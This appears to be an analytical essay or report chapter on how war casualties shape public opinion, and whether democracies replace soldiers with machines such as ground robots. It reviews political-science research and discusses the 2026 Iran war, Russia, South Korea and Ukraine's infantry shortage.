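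Under the formula, halving a war's casualties raises public support by only about 4.5 points, whether the toll falls from 1,000 to 500 or from 10,000 to 5,000. A government has to cut casualties by nine-tenths to gain 15 points. If Mueller was right, robots that took over a few of an army's dangerous jobs would save many lives but change public opinion little.

Cumulative casualties, like the length of a war, can only rise, so anything that makes people steadily wearier, such as taxes or boredom, will look in the data like a reaction to casualties. A formula based on cumulative casualties also cannot explain why public support for a war sometimes recovers.

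Scott Gartner and Gary Segura raised a different objection in the late 1990s. Late in a long war, Mueller's curve is so flat that recent deaths barely change the support it predicts. If 40,000 soldiers have already died, the curve predicts that 2,000 more deaths in a month will lower support by about 0.3 points, and 200 deaths by about 0.03. No poll could detect the difference, yet people surely notice when monthly deaths rise tenfold. Gartner and Segura found that recent casualties explained American opinion better when losses were accelerating, and the cumulative total explained it better when losses were slowing.

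They also thought that people judge a war partly by what happens near them. With Michael Wilkening, they matched individual Americans' opinions of the Vietnam War with losses from the places where those people lived, and found more opposition where recent local losses were heavier. David Karol and Edward Miguel later found a similar pattern in votes. They compared states that had suffered more and fewer casualties in Iraq, and estimated that the war's dead and wounded reduced George W. Bush's share of the national vote by about two percentage points in 2004, when he won re-election.

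### Whether losses or the prospect of defeat matters more

Support for the Iraq War depended on more than the number of soldiers killed. *Success Matters* (Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver, 2006) argues that Americans will tolerate considerable losses if they believe that a war is right and, above all, that their side will win.

Part of their evidence was Bush's approval rating between March 2003 and October 2004. They related it to the logarithm of total American battle deaths, controlled for the economy and other influences, and let the effect of deaths vary between three phases of the war. Approval rose during the invasion despite the deaths, then fell steadily during the occupation as deaths mounted. After the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004, soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval stayed around 50%.

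The rest came from surveys between October 2003 and October 2004. The researchers asked people how many American deaths they would accept, whether attacking Iraq had been right and whether the United States would succeed. Beliefs about whether the war was right and whether it would succeed each influenced the other's effect, but expected success best predicted how many deaths people would accept. According to the article, a president could win over people with moderate doubts about the war by persuading them that victory was very likely. Peter Feaver was by then working for the National Security Council in the White House.

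In the 2006 exchange *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, Louis Klarevas disagreed with Gelpi and Reifler about both the data and the conclusion. He objected that a president's approval rating depends on many things besides the war, such as Hurricane Katrina and petrol prices. He also thought it artificial to divide the deaths by phase of the war when news reports nearly always gave the running total.

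Klarevas's more damaging objection drew on later polls. In polls from the first half of 2006, small majorities of Americans still expected the United States to succeed in Iraq, yet about 60% disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Klarevas asked how people could be optimistic about the war and still oppose it if expected success drove support. He proposed that the public weighs the cause against the losses. A weak cause such as nation-building in Somalia could justify a few dozen deaths at most, while the Second World War could justify hundreds of thousands.

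Klarevas also reexamined a 1990s survey that Feaver and Christopher Gelpi had used to argue that the casualty-averse American public was a myth. The average number of deaths respondents said they would accept to stop Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction was about 30,000, but the median was 500 and the most common answer was 100. A few people willing to accept very large losses had raised the average. A president who relied on it would have lost majority support long before deaths reached 30,000.

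Gelpi and Jason Reifler replied that Bush's overall approval tracked approval of his handling of Iraq almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. They had in fact used the running total of deaths, letting only its effect differ between phases. When they extended their data to mid-2005, they found that deaths had no effect on approval around the time of Iraq's successful elections in January 2005, but began to erode it again in the spring as the situation worsened.

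Gelpi and Reifler answered the puzzle of the optimistic opponents by looking at change over time. Between October 2004 and June 2006, the share of Americans who expected success fell by 10 points, and disapproval rose by about 10. Half the public still wanted to keep troops in Iraq until it was stable, while 47% wanted them home as soon as possible. But deaths rose two and a half times over the same period, so these figures fit Klarevas's explanation equally well. Gelpi and Reifler admitted that such a comparison could not distinguish between the two explanations, and relied on the statistical model instead.

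Adam Berinsky and James Druckman raised a deeper problem in a 2007 review of this research. People who already support a war may say that it will succeed because they support it, in which case expected success cannot explain their support. The question about acceptable deaths has the same weakness, because someone who opposes a war will naturally say that it is not worth another life. Survey experiments can avoid this problem because the researcher decides which respondents read that a mission will probably succeed. Gelpi and Reifler cited experiments of this kind from Feaver and Gelpi's book *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). But people change their minds more easily about an invented mission than about a war that their party has been arguing over for years.

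Berinsky argues that most people take their view of a war from politicians they trust. In his study of opinion during the Second World War and the Iraq War, described in Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, he disputes the idea that people weigh a war's benefits against its drawbacks as events unfold. In one of his experiments, telling people the true number of American deaths in Iraq made little difference to their support for the war. If he is right, a government can lose many soldiers without much protest when the opposition backs the war. If the opposition attacks the war, the government may get no credit for keeping deaths low.

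Baum and Groeling (2010), in *Reality Asserts Itself*, combine the two views. Early in a war, politicians know far more than the public and can shape how people see it. As the war goes on, voters learn more from other sources and become harder to persuade. Their account fits Iraq better than either extreme, because Bush began with broad support but by 2006 could not persuade the public to support the war again.

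In *Iraq the Vote* (2007), Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver found that people's willingness to accept further deaths depended more on whether they expected the war to succeed, while their vote in 2004 depended more on whether they thought the war had been right. A leader can therefore lose votes for starting a war that the public is willing to continue.

### American losses in the 2026 war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 became very unpopular while American losses were still small, which makes it an unusual test of the political price of soldiers' deaths. By late October, according to Pentagon figures in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026), enemy fire had killed 11 American service members and wounded 865. Another 12 had died of other causes, including six in the crash of a refuelling aircraft.

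The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll* (2026) reported that 61% of Americans called the use of force against Iran a mistake in a Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos survey published at the start of May. The article compared the war with two earlier wars at the point when each had become about as unpopular.

| War | When | Called it a mistake | American deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1971 | 61% | more than 50,000 |
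| Iraq | Spring 2006 | 59% | 2,402 |
| Iran | Spring 2026 | 61% | 13 |

At Mueller's rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase, opposition at 13 deaths should have been more than 50 points lower than at 50,000. His formula allows each war to start from a different level of support, so the comparison does not refute it. But something other than deaths must explain why this war started with so little support.

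Most Americans opposed the Iran war from the beginning. PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reported 56% against and 44% in favour in the days after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Support had barely changed since January, before the war began. Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) notes that modern American wars usually have early public support, or at least a brief surge of loyalty to the president, and that this one had neither.

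According to ABC News (2026), 63% of respondents to a Washington Post poll in early March, when the toll included seven service members killed in action, called the number of American casualties unacceptable given the war's goals and costs. This is weak evidence of extreme sensitivity to casualties, because the wording invited people who saw no point in the war to reject any losses at all, as Berinsky and Druckman would have predicted. SSRS's *What do Americans think about the U.S. war with Iran* (2026) reports that the same poll of 1,005 adults found less opposition to the strikes than when they began, although more soldiers had died by then.

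Republicans also predicted their own reactions to casualties poorly. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the first days of the war in which 55% of Republicans approved of the strikes, and 42% said they would be less likely to support the campaign if American troops were killed or injured. Two months later, after 13 deaths, 79% of Republicans in a Washington Post/ABC/Ipsos poll said attacking Iran had been right. The two polls asked different questions, so Republican support may not have grown by that much, but it clearly did not collapse.

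Party loyalty still had a strong influence on opinion in July, when AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* found that 61% of Republicans, 10% of Democrats and 33% of Americans overall thought the war had been worth fighting. Berinsky's explanation predicts such a gap when a war divides the parties. Polling also gives some support to Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver's explanation, since fewer than two in ten Americans had called the military action successful in the spring, and 65% doubted that a deal would stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

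Many voters felt the war mainly through prices. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz to nearly all shipping raised the cost of oil, and by spring more than four in ten Americans said petrol prices were making them drive less and cut household spending. In November, Lange (2026) reported in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* that 71% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war. The midterm elections had just given Democrats a majority in Congress, but voters were also concerned about living costs and tariffs, so the result cannot show how much soldiers' deaths influenced their votes.

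Most Americans would probably still have opposed this war if no American troops had died. Robots cannot lower the price of oil or make a doubtful war look justified. They can prevent only the political damage caused by soldiers' deaths, which seems to have been small in this case.

### Autocrats who avoided losses

Russia took great care to limit its losses in Syria, where it intervened in September 2015 to save Bashar al-Assad's government. Its aircraft did much of the fighting, while Syrian troops, Hezbollah and other militias backed by Iran supplied most of the infantry. Russia also sent special forces, advisers and military police, but never a large ground army. A senior Russian legislator said the military lost 112 people in the first three years, nearly half of them when two aircraft went down.

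The official count left out mercenaries. The Wagner Group fought in some of the worst ground battles, and American air strikes killed a large number of its men near Deir ez-Zor in February 2018. The Russian government could deny responsibility for them in a way it could not for soldiers. Putin had also made military deaths in peacetime "special operations" a state secret in May 2015, four months before the intervention. The use of mercenaries and the secrecy law both suggest that he cared what Russians thought of casualties.

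In September 2015, more than two-thirds of Russians polled by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, opposed sending troops to fight for Assad. Many remembered the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers, and the wars in Chechnya, when soldiers' mothers organised some of the most effective protests in the country. Russia may have relied on air power and local allies partly because it feared public opinion, but they were also cheap, and they kept Assad in power for nine years.

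The same government later accepted thousands of times as many deaths in Ukraine, but it still tried to control who died. In March 2022 Putin promised that conscripts, whose parents had not agreed to a war, would not fight in Ukraine. The next day the defence ministry had to admit that some were already there. When he called up 300,000 reservists that September, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. His approval in Levada's polls fell only modestly, from 83% to 77%, though people in an autocracy may hide their disapproval. He has nevertheless not repeated the call-up.

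Saddam Hussein also tried to limit his army's losses in the early years of his war with Iran. Iraq relied on artillery and fortifications, and the government gave bereaved families money, land and cars. Saddam had particular reason to worry about casualties because many of his infantrymen were Shia Muslims whom Iran was urging to rebel. Selectorate theory doesn't easily explain his policy, since these soldiers were outside his winning coalition. But they were armed and could desert or mutiny.

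Autocrats also differ in how much others can constrain them. Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), separates dictators who answer to a party leadership or a group of officers from those who personally control appointments and the security services. She found that civilian leaders in the constrained group were about as cautious in starting conflicts as democratic leaders. Personal dictators started more conflicts, lost more often, and were more likely to keep power after a defeat. They come closest to the idea of an autocrat who can freely sacrifice soldiers, but even they have to keep their armies obedient.

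### Democracies that bore them

Ukraine's government has endured losses on a scale that no democracy had suffered for decades. CSIS's estimate of the Ukrainian dead amounts to three or four per thousand of the country's population before the 2022 invasion. Mediazona and Meduza's estimate of the Russian dead amounts to about five per thousand Russians. The two death rates are surprisingly close, given how differently the countries treat their infantry.

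Most Ukrainians regard the war as a fight for the country's survival. If Ukraine surrendered, Russia would occupy more of the country, and the soldiers would not come home to a normal life. Ukrainians have seen what Russian troops did to civilians in Bucha. A leader who surrendered to save lives might cause more deaths.

Support for fighting on has still fallen. Gallup found in 2022 that 73% of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory. By July 2025 only 24% did, and 69% wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. Exhaustion had made Ukrainians want talks, but most people in other polls that year rejected handing over land that Russia had not captured. The government's trouble with desertion and the draft is also a sign of exhaustion.

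Ukraine is an imperfect test of whether voters punish a leader for losses, because martial law postponed the presidential election due in 2024. Volodymyr Zelensky has still had to worry about protests, allies and parliament. Democracies fighting for their survival often suspend elections, which are supposed to make them sensitive to deaths. Britain, for similar reasons, did not hold a general election during most of either world war.

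In *Bear Any Burden?* (2010), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied wars between states since 1900 and found that highly democratic countries suffered significantly fewer military and civilian deaths. They attributed this to stronger armed forces, more powerful allies, better strategies and fighting away from home. Regime type therefore has some effect, though part of it comes from democracies' wealth and allies. The finding doesn't show how many deaths voters in democracies would have tolerated.

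### What predicts tolerance better than regime type

The stakes of the war seem to matter most. The United States accepted about 400,000 deaths in the Second World War but left Somalia after a few dozen, with essentially the same constitution. Under the same president, Russia kept its losses low in Syria and let them become enormous in Ukraine, though repression at home had grown much harsher by then. Differences this large within one country are hard to attribute to its type of government.

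The purpose of a war also matters when national survival is not at risk. Bruce Jentleson's *The Pretty Prudent Public* (1992) found that Americans were more willing to use force to restrain an aggressor than to change another country's government. Belief in eventual victory probably raises tolerance of deaths further, although Berinsky and Druckman's objection makes it hard to say by how much. Agreement between the main political parties and control over the news also help a government.

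Regime type has its clearest indirect effect through control over the news. Russia keeps its death toll secret. When the Pentagon lowered the count of Americans killed in the Iran war in its public database in July 2026, journalists noticed by reviewing the figures themselves, and ABC News' *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead and wounded* (2026) described the questions and outrage that followed. Families still learn of deaths that a government hides from the public, but those deaths do less to turn other people against a war.

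The political price of a war can depend as much on how an army recruits its soldiers as on how many of them die. In survey experiments, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a war if it required conscription, particularly if they might be drafted themselves. Putin's preference for volunteers suggests that he expects Russians to react the same way. A professional or well-paid army lets both democratic and autocratic governments fight with less resistance at home.

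A democratic government therefore has the most to gain politically from sparing soldiers in wars of choice over stakes that voters consider small. Ukraine is close to the opposite case, since it is fighting for survival and is short of soldiers.

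## Do democracies replace soldiers with machines?

A government with strong political reasons to spare its soldiers can stay out of the war, persuade allies to do the fighting, train its troops better or buy machines. Whether it buys machines also depends on how rich the country is and how much it has to pay for soldiers.

War deaths alone cannot separate the effect of democracy from other influences. FPRI compares the 418,500 Americans who died in the Second World War with 24 million Soviet dead in arguing that the United States uses technology and industry to offset human losses. But the United States was also far richer than the Soviet Union and never faced a German invasion. To isolate democracy's effect, researchers have to compare democracies with autocracies that have similar wealth and numbers of potential recruits.

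### What soldiers and machines cost

Economists call soldiers labour and equipment capital. Suppose a government needs to keep a stretch of front supplied for a year. Ten soldiers can do it for 500,000, and machines that would do it equally well cost 700,000. If soldiers do the work, the government expects one of them to die. The machines cost 200,000 more, so it buys them only if avoiding that death is worth more than 200,000 to it. In general, a government buys machines when:

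machine cost − soldier cost < expected deaths avoided × value of avoiding one death

The value in the formula is whatever the government would pay to avoid a death, for any reason. It reflects lost votes, moral concern, and the cost of training a replacement and compensating the family. Even a ruler indifferent to his soldiers' lives has to count some of the financial costs. In March 2022 Vladimir Putin promised 5 million roubles to the family of each Russian soldier killed in Ukraine.

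Suppose a democracy values a soldier's life at 300,000 and an autocracy values it at 50,000. At these prices, the democracy buys machines and the autocracy sends soldiers, as the popular argument predicts. If wages double in both countries, ten soldiers cost 1,000,000, and machines save 300,000 even for a government that puts no value on the soldier's life, so both countries buy them. If wages had doubled only in the democracy, an observer might attribute its choice of machines to its voters when the higher wages were enough to explain it.

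The number of expected deaths also matters. With five expected deaths instead of one, machines are worth buying if a government values avoiding each death at more than 40,000, so the autocracy's 50,000 is enough. With one death expected every ten years, the government would need to value avoiding it at more than 2 million. Governments buy much of their equipment in peacetime, when they can only guess how many soldiers a future war would kill.

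Remote-controlled machines need operators, so higher wages make them more expensive too. If the machines cost 700,000, including 200,000 in wages for four operators, doubling wages raises the total to 900,000. That is only 100,000 less than ten soldiers would cost at the higher wage. High wages therefore give a government a stronger reason to want autonomous machines than remote-controlled ones.

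### Gartzke's test

Erik Gartzke, an American political scientist, tested the link between democracy and military equipment in *Democracy and the Preparation for War* (2001). He looked at how countries built their armed forces rather than how many casualties they suffered, because casualties also depend on the enemy, the terrain and luck. A government that fears casualties can be expected to buy more equipment and rely on fewer soldiers.

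In one model, a state produces security from labour and capital, and uses more of whichever is abundant. A poor country with many young men builds a large, lightly equipped army. A rich country, where workers are expensive and capital is plentiful, builds a smaller, better equipped one. Fear of casualties would make a state less willing to use soldiers, so it should push a democracy further towards equipment than an autocracy with the same resources.

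Gartzke compared military spending with the number of people in uniform across many countries and years. National wealth and the supply of labour explained the mix of soldiers and equipment, and democracy did not explain it once he controlled for both. On this account, democracies tend to have heavily equipped forces because they tend to be rich.

This is the most direct evidence against the claim that democracies replace soldiers because they are democracies, but it has two weaknesses. First, spending per soldier includes the soldier's pay, so if two armies have identical equipment and one pays three times as much, the better-paid army will appear to use more capital. Richer countries tend to pay soldiers more, so the measure exaggerates the effect of wealth. Second, if democracy helps countries grow rich, controlling for wealth also removes part of democracy's effect.

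*The Army You Have* (Sechser and Saunders, 2010) avoids the problem with pay by studying mechanisation, which is how heavily an army relies on tanks and armoured vehicles relative to soldiers, from 1979 to 2001. But counting vehicles leaves out aircraft, missiles and drones, all of which rich democracies spend heavily on.

Mechanisation can also serve a ruler who has no interest in saving lives. *Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état*, an article on the science news site Phys.org, describes research in which states with more mechanised armies faced a lower risk of a coup. An autocrat who fears his officers more than voters might therefore prefer vehicles to soldiers. Causation could also run the other way, if rulers who expect a coup refuse to give their officers tanks.

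### Caverley's voter

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the American political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that democracy pushes states towards equipment because of voters' self-interest rather than concern for soldiers' lives. He thinks the average voter finds military force more attractive when few people she knows will die and somebody richer will pay, and a high-technology army meets both conditions.

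The theory starts from a standard model of voting and taxes, in which the voter in the middle of the range decides a majority vote on how much to spend. This voter usually earns less than average, because a few very high incomes pull the average up.

Suppose a country has five voters, with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150, and funds new weapons costing 30 with a 10% income tax. The middle voter earns 40 and pays 4, while the average income is 60 and the average payment is 6. If each voter thinks the extra security is worth 5, the three poorest gain and outvote the other two. The country then spends 30 on weapons that its citizens together value at only 25. If everyone earned 60, each would pay 6 and vote no.

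Caverley sees moral hazard in democracies because the deciding voter bears less than her share of a war's cost. Conscription would take away that advantage, since her own son might be drafted. She therefore has reason to demand an army that uses tax-funded equipment in place of soldiers, and to support using it in wars that are not worth their full cost.

France's war in Algeria shows how a democracy can spare its own citizens without replacing soldiers with machines. France protected its voters partly by spending more money and partly by putting other people's lives at risk. Between the end of 1955 and 1957, it raised its force in Algeria from 180,000 to 450,000 men, while annual spending on the war rose from $137 million to $1.1 billion, so spending per soldier more than tripled. Numerous exemptions kept most middle-class sons out of the war, and locally recruited Algerians made up 90%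 of the units that pacified the countryside. In a September 1957 poll, 51% of French people named the war as the country's most important problem, but only 9% called it the most important problem for themselves and their families.

In surveys from 37 democracies, Caverley found that people with lower incomes were more likely to support higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, they were also more likely to support using the military in foreign policy. These findings fit his theory, although poorer people may favour military spending for other reasons, such as jobs in the armed forces or arms factories.

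The other part concerns what governments do. To study this, Caverley (2014) built a new dataset with three measures of military equipment per soldier, presented in *Analyses of arming and war*, the book's main statistical chapter. He found that democracies respond to a strategic threat by spending a larger share of their defence budgets on equipment. Caverley was asking how democracies change their mix of soldiers and equipment when they feel threatened, whereas Gartzke asked whether their mix is generally different. Both could be right if democracies normally have much the same mix as equally rich autocracies but buy more equipment when threatened.

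### Whether voters really demand it

Four scholars debated the book with Caverley in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (Lake, Coyne and colleagues, 2016). They praised the research but mainly questioned whether voters have as much influence as the book claims, or think the way it describes at all.

David Lake pointed out that the model of voting and taxes has little empirical support in other areas of policy. If the median voter could make the rich pay for armies, she should also be able to make them pay for much else, but studies find less redistribution than the model predicts. Taxes on wages and consumption fall heavily on people with ordinary incomes. The rich also influence policy through campaign donations, the media and threats to move their money abroad.

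Caverley replied that defence may be an exception. It resembles insurance, which middle-class voters tend to support more readily than direct transfers to the poor, and people believe it benefits everyone. He also noted that the federal taxes that fund the American military are among the most progressive in the world. He conceded that the most unequal democracies appear to have less heavily equipped armies than moderately unequal ones, perhaps because their middle voter is too poor to want even a small tax, or because the rich govern in practice.

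Elizabeth Saunders, who had worked on mechanisation with Todd Sechser, distinguished two versions of the theory. In the strong version, voters push leaders towards a high-technology army and an aggressive policy. In the weak version, voters who bear little of the cost let leaders do as they like. She thought the weak version more plausible, because most voters pay little attention to foreign policy and take their views from politicians.

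Caverley and Saunders disagreed most concretely about Vietnam. Caverley argued that three American administrations relied on firepower there because they thought the public preferred it to a war that needed more troops. Saunders answered that President John F. Kennedy wanted a strategy of deep involvement in Vietnamese local affairs, which the army resisted. On her account, the generals themselves preferred firepower, so voters need not have influenced the choice. Caverley maintained that his theory better explains what stayed the same under all three presidents, including their appointments, spending and military doctrine.

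In his general reply to Saunders, Caverley accepts that ordinary voters rarely start wars. But he argues that elected leaders still need their consent, and that a high-technology army makes it easier to obtain. For the question of whether democracies buy more machines, it makes no practical difference whether voters demand them or leaders buy them to win voters' consent.

Pascal Vennesson objected that nobody had shown that voters calculate as Caverley's theory requires. Psychologists have found that people often do not, and polls of what voters want cannot show how they reached those views. Vennesson also thought that Caverley risked selecting evidence that suited the theory in his historical chapters. In the exchange with Lake and colleagues, Caverley readily admitted that his cases were one-sided. He had chosen them because they were important and hard for his theory to explain, and he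 did not claim that it fully explained any of them. The cases therefore mainly show that the theory is plausible, and the argument for it has to rely more on the statistics.

According to the economist Christopher Coyne, Northrop Grumman, the American maker of the Global Hawk surveillance drone, used lobbyists and political connections to keep one version in production after members of the Air Force had suggested dropping it. The aircraft also had operating flaws. A democracy may therefore buy machines because their makers are influential, and a purchase alone is not evidence that anyone wanted to protect soldiers.

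Lake also applied the theory to autocracies. A ruler who depends on rich supporters would tax the poor or conscript them, and would therefore favour large numbers of soldiers over equipment. This is close to the popular picture of Russia. Caverley answered that modern war is expensive and the poor have little money to tax. He added that every major country had several drone programmes, whatever its form of government. That is a reasonable reply to Lake, but it weakens the broader claim about democracies, because voters cannot be the main reason for building drones if all major states build them.

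### What democracies spend

Democracies generally spend less on defence than autocracies, although they might be expected to spend more if voters can make the rich pay for armies. Brauner (2014) examined up to 112 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that democracies devoted a smaller share of national income to the military. She concluded that the type of government influenced spending, not the reverse.

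Blum (2020), in *Democracy's Third Wave and National Defense Spending*, studied 110 countries from 1972 to 2013, a period in which many dictatorships became democracies. Defence spending as a share of national income fell by about 10% in countries that democratised. Following the same countries over time is more persuasive than comparing countries such as Sweden and Saudi Arabia, which differ in many other ways. But many of these countries democratised as the Cold War was ending, when military budgets were falling in much of the world.

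According to *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* (2021), democracies spend considerably less on their militaries than other states when they see no significant external threat, but not when they see one. This helps to explain why the United States and Israel are exceptions. It also fits Caverley's finding that democracies turn to equipment when threatened, and suggests that the threats a country faces may predict its demand for military robots better than whether it is a democracy.

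A democracy's total military budget does not show whether it is replacing soldiers with machines, because it can spend less overall while spending a larger share on machines. A democracy that halved its army and kept all its aircraft would have a smaller budget but more equipment per soldier.

### Conscripts, volunteers and war deaths

A government that drafts soldiers can pay them less than they would demand as volunteers. In the invented example, conscripts on half pay would cost 250,000, and the government would buy machines only if it valued avoiding one death at more than 450,000. The military budget does not include the earnings the conscripts lose or the danger they face.

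In *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) treated conscription as a seizure of property and argued that states waste what they do not pay for. A government that has to recruit soldiers at market wages should therefore train them better and risk them less. To test this, the researchers collected data on 98 wars and campaigns between 1815 and 2001, with a separate entry for each country that took part. Of the 286 armies whose recruitment method they could identify, only 52 relied entirely on volunteers.

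In their simplest statistical model, conscript armies suffered about 2.3 times as many deaths as volunteer armies. Regime type had no statistically significant effect. They then let the effect of conscription vary with the type of government and with whether a country had started the war. Leaving out cases with more than a million deaths, the model predicted these losses:

| Country | Deaths with a volunteer army | Deaths with a conscript army |
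|---|---|---|
| Autocracy that started the war | 5,542 | 32,129 |
| Democracy that started the war | 11,080 | 16,596 |
| Autocracy that another state attacked | 19,638 | 36,505 |
| Democracy that another state attacked | 6,480 | 156,166 |

Volunteer armies do better in every row, but neither type of government consistently does better than the other. Democracies that were attacked and used conscripts have the highest figure. Many of them were fighting for survival, including countries that Germany attacked in the world wars. Horowitz and colleagues separated wars of survival from other wars and found that democracies fighting for survival accepted losses much as autocracies did.

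The exact numbers are not very reliable. The data contain only four clear cases in which a democracy with a volunteer army was attacked, and five in which an autocracy with a volunteer army was. The predictions also vary so widely that the standard deviation in each category is larger than the average. Conscript armies tend to be larger, which would raise their total deaths even if each soldier faced the same risk, but the researchers report that controlling for army size did not change their result. The effect of conscription remained after they also controlled for wealth and technology, although the statistical evidence for it became weaker.

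Democracy may still matter indirectly, through recruitment. Among the clear-cut cases in Horowitz and colleagues' data, democracies used volunteer armies in 23 of 72 (32%) and autocracies in 14 of 95 (15%). The researchers suggest that autocracies struggle to attract volunteers because many citizens do not regard the government as legitimate, and because their rulers are reluctant to pay full wages. Russia's large enlistment bonuses suggest that an autocracy can overcome the first problem if it is willing to pay. Such bonuses also make its soldiers more expensive, which gives it the same financial reason to buy machines as a democracy with a volunteer army.

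A democracy can also reduce its losses without buying more equipment. Valentino and colleagues noted that powerful allies help. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015), by Gartzke, Benjamin Graham and Christopher Fariss, argues that democracies win wars partly because they fight in larger and more powerful coalitions. Allies contribute soldiers as well as equipment, and some of the soldiers who die are theirs.

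Better soldiers can also keep a country's death toll low. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, attribute much of democracies' apparent success in battle to more skilled people, good relations between governments and their armies, and Western cultural background. These traits often accompany democracy, but an autocracy can have some of them. A low death toll is therefore weak evidence that a country has replaced its soldiers with machines.

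### Countries running out of young people

South Korea's army is not losing soldiers in battle, but the country's shrinking number of young men gives it a strong reason to use machines. The armed forces shrank by 20% in six years, to 450,000, according to defence ministry figures released by a lawmaker, Choo Mi-ae, in August 2025. The number of 20-year-old men fell by 30% over the same period, to about 230,000.

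Most South Korean conscripts serve for 18 months. Even if every man of conscription age were fit and served, the country could have only about 345,000 conscripts at a time, and professionals would have to fill the remaining places. About 238,000 children were born in South Korea in 2024, roughly 122,000 of them boys. When those boys reach 20 in the 2040s, year-groups of that size will supply at most about 183,000 conscripts at a time under the present rules, while North Korea has more than a million people in uniform today.

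In this situation the number of available soldiers matters more than what they cost. If a task needs ten soldiers and only six exist, the government has to use machines, give up the task or change who serves. South Korea could lengthen service, conscript women or hire more professionals, but each option would be unpopular or expensive. It could face this choice even if it placed no particular value on a soldier's life.

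Democracy has made conscripts more expensive in South Korea. In 2017 a conscript sergeant earned about 216,000 won a month. By 2025 the figure was 1.5 million, after presidential candidates had competed for young men's votes by promising better pay. That was still below the full-time minimum wage of about 2.1 million won, but the sevenfold rise makes conscripts considerably more expensive relative to machines. Elections can therefore encourage automation even without fear of casualties.

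Autocracies face the same demographic pressure. Annual births fell by about 40% in Russia between 1990 and 1999, and by slightly more in Ukraine between 1990 and 2001. People born in the years with the fewest births are now in their mid-twenties, so both countries went to war with unusually few young men. Ukraine responded partly by protecting them. It kept its minimum age for mobilisation at 27 until 2024, when it lowered it to 25, and resisted American pressure to go further.

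China's shortage will come later. Births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024, so the number of 18-year-olds will fall steeply between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s. But China's armed forces have about 2 million members and will still need only a small share of each year's young people. The army may have to compete harder with civilian employers, but it will not run out of recruits as South Korea's could.

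### How much of the incentive comes from democracy

Wealth probably matters more than democracy, since wages differ so much between countries. In the invented example, cutting wages to a tenth would reduce the cost of ten soldiers to 50,000. A poor democracy with those wages would buy machines only if it valued avoiding one death at more than 650,000, while the rich country with doubled wages would buy them whatever value it placed on avoiding a death. A shortage of young people can matter just as much, but only in countries whose armies need a large share of them.

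Democracy seems to add a smaller incentive to replace soldiers with machines, mainly when a country feels threatened or wants to fight a war of choice without calling up its citizens. Gartzke's result is evidence against a large general effect, while Caverley's supports a more limited one. Some of democracy's influence comes through higher military pay and volunteer recruitment, which a rich autocracy can also adopt.

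None of these tests covers robot forces. Their data end years before the war in Ukraine, and the equipment in them is mostly tanks, aircraft and other crewed machines. A tank may replace many riflemen, but still puts its crew at risk. A ground robot spares its operator almost all of that risk, so a government that fears casualties has more reason to buy one than it had to buy a tank.

Robots may also be far cheaper than the equipment in these studies, which would make both wealth and casualty aversion less important. If the machines in the example cost 400,000 instead of 700,000, they would be cheaper than soldiers at the original wages, and even a government that placed no value on its soldiers' lives would buy them.

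## Ukraine's ground robots against Russia's infantry assaults

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a real test of the argument. Ukraine's elected government is short of soldiers and faces repeated infantry assaults from a larger autocracy, and it has ordered tens of thousands of ground robots.

### Too few soldiers

Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reported that Ukraine's frontline units often had only 50% to 60% of their intended soldiers, and some had 30%. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Soldiers usually hold such a line in groups of two or three, so their posts can be more than a kilometre apart. Rifles are of little use beyond a few hundred metres, so most attackers could walk between two posts without coming within rifle range of either.

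Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Analysts estimate that the army is 300,000 soldiers short. The average frontline soldier is 43 to 45 years old, according to a widely repeated figure from 2024.

ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026) found some units still at half strength in October, and a defence ministry official said, "There just are not enough people." Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59, including wounded veterans and others who cannot serve. The armed forces have about 1 million members, but only a small fraction are at the front.

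Shortages also make losses worse. Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that units cannot rotate often enough, which exhausts soldiers and raises casualties. Weak units lose more people and need constant replacements. Units also lose soldiers to absence without leave. The commander of one mechanised brigade said it had recorded up to 380 cases a month when he took over in spring 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026). A Ukrainian brigade has a few thousand soldiers, so it could not survive many months at that rate.

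In June the government offered infantry soldiers higher pay and fixed terms of service. Fedorov also wanted to disband weak units and strengthen good ones. President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced him in July with Yevhenii Khmara, who has said he will continue these changes.

### The target of 200 casualties per square kilometre

Ukraine's defence minister, Fedorov, wanted Russia to suffer at least 200 casualties for every square kilometre it captured, which he told reporters was "a level of losses at which further advance becomes impossible". He also set a target of 50,000 Russian losses a month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Defense minister reveals Ukraine's strategic goal* (2026).

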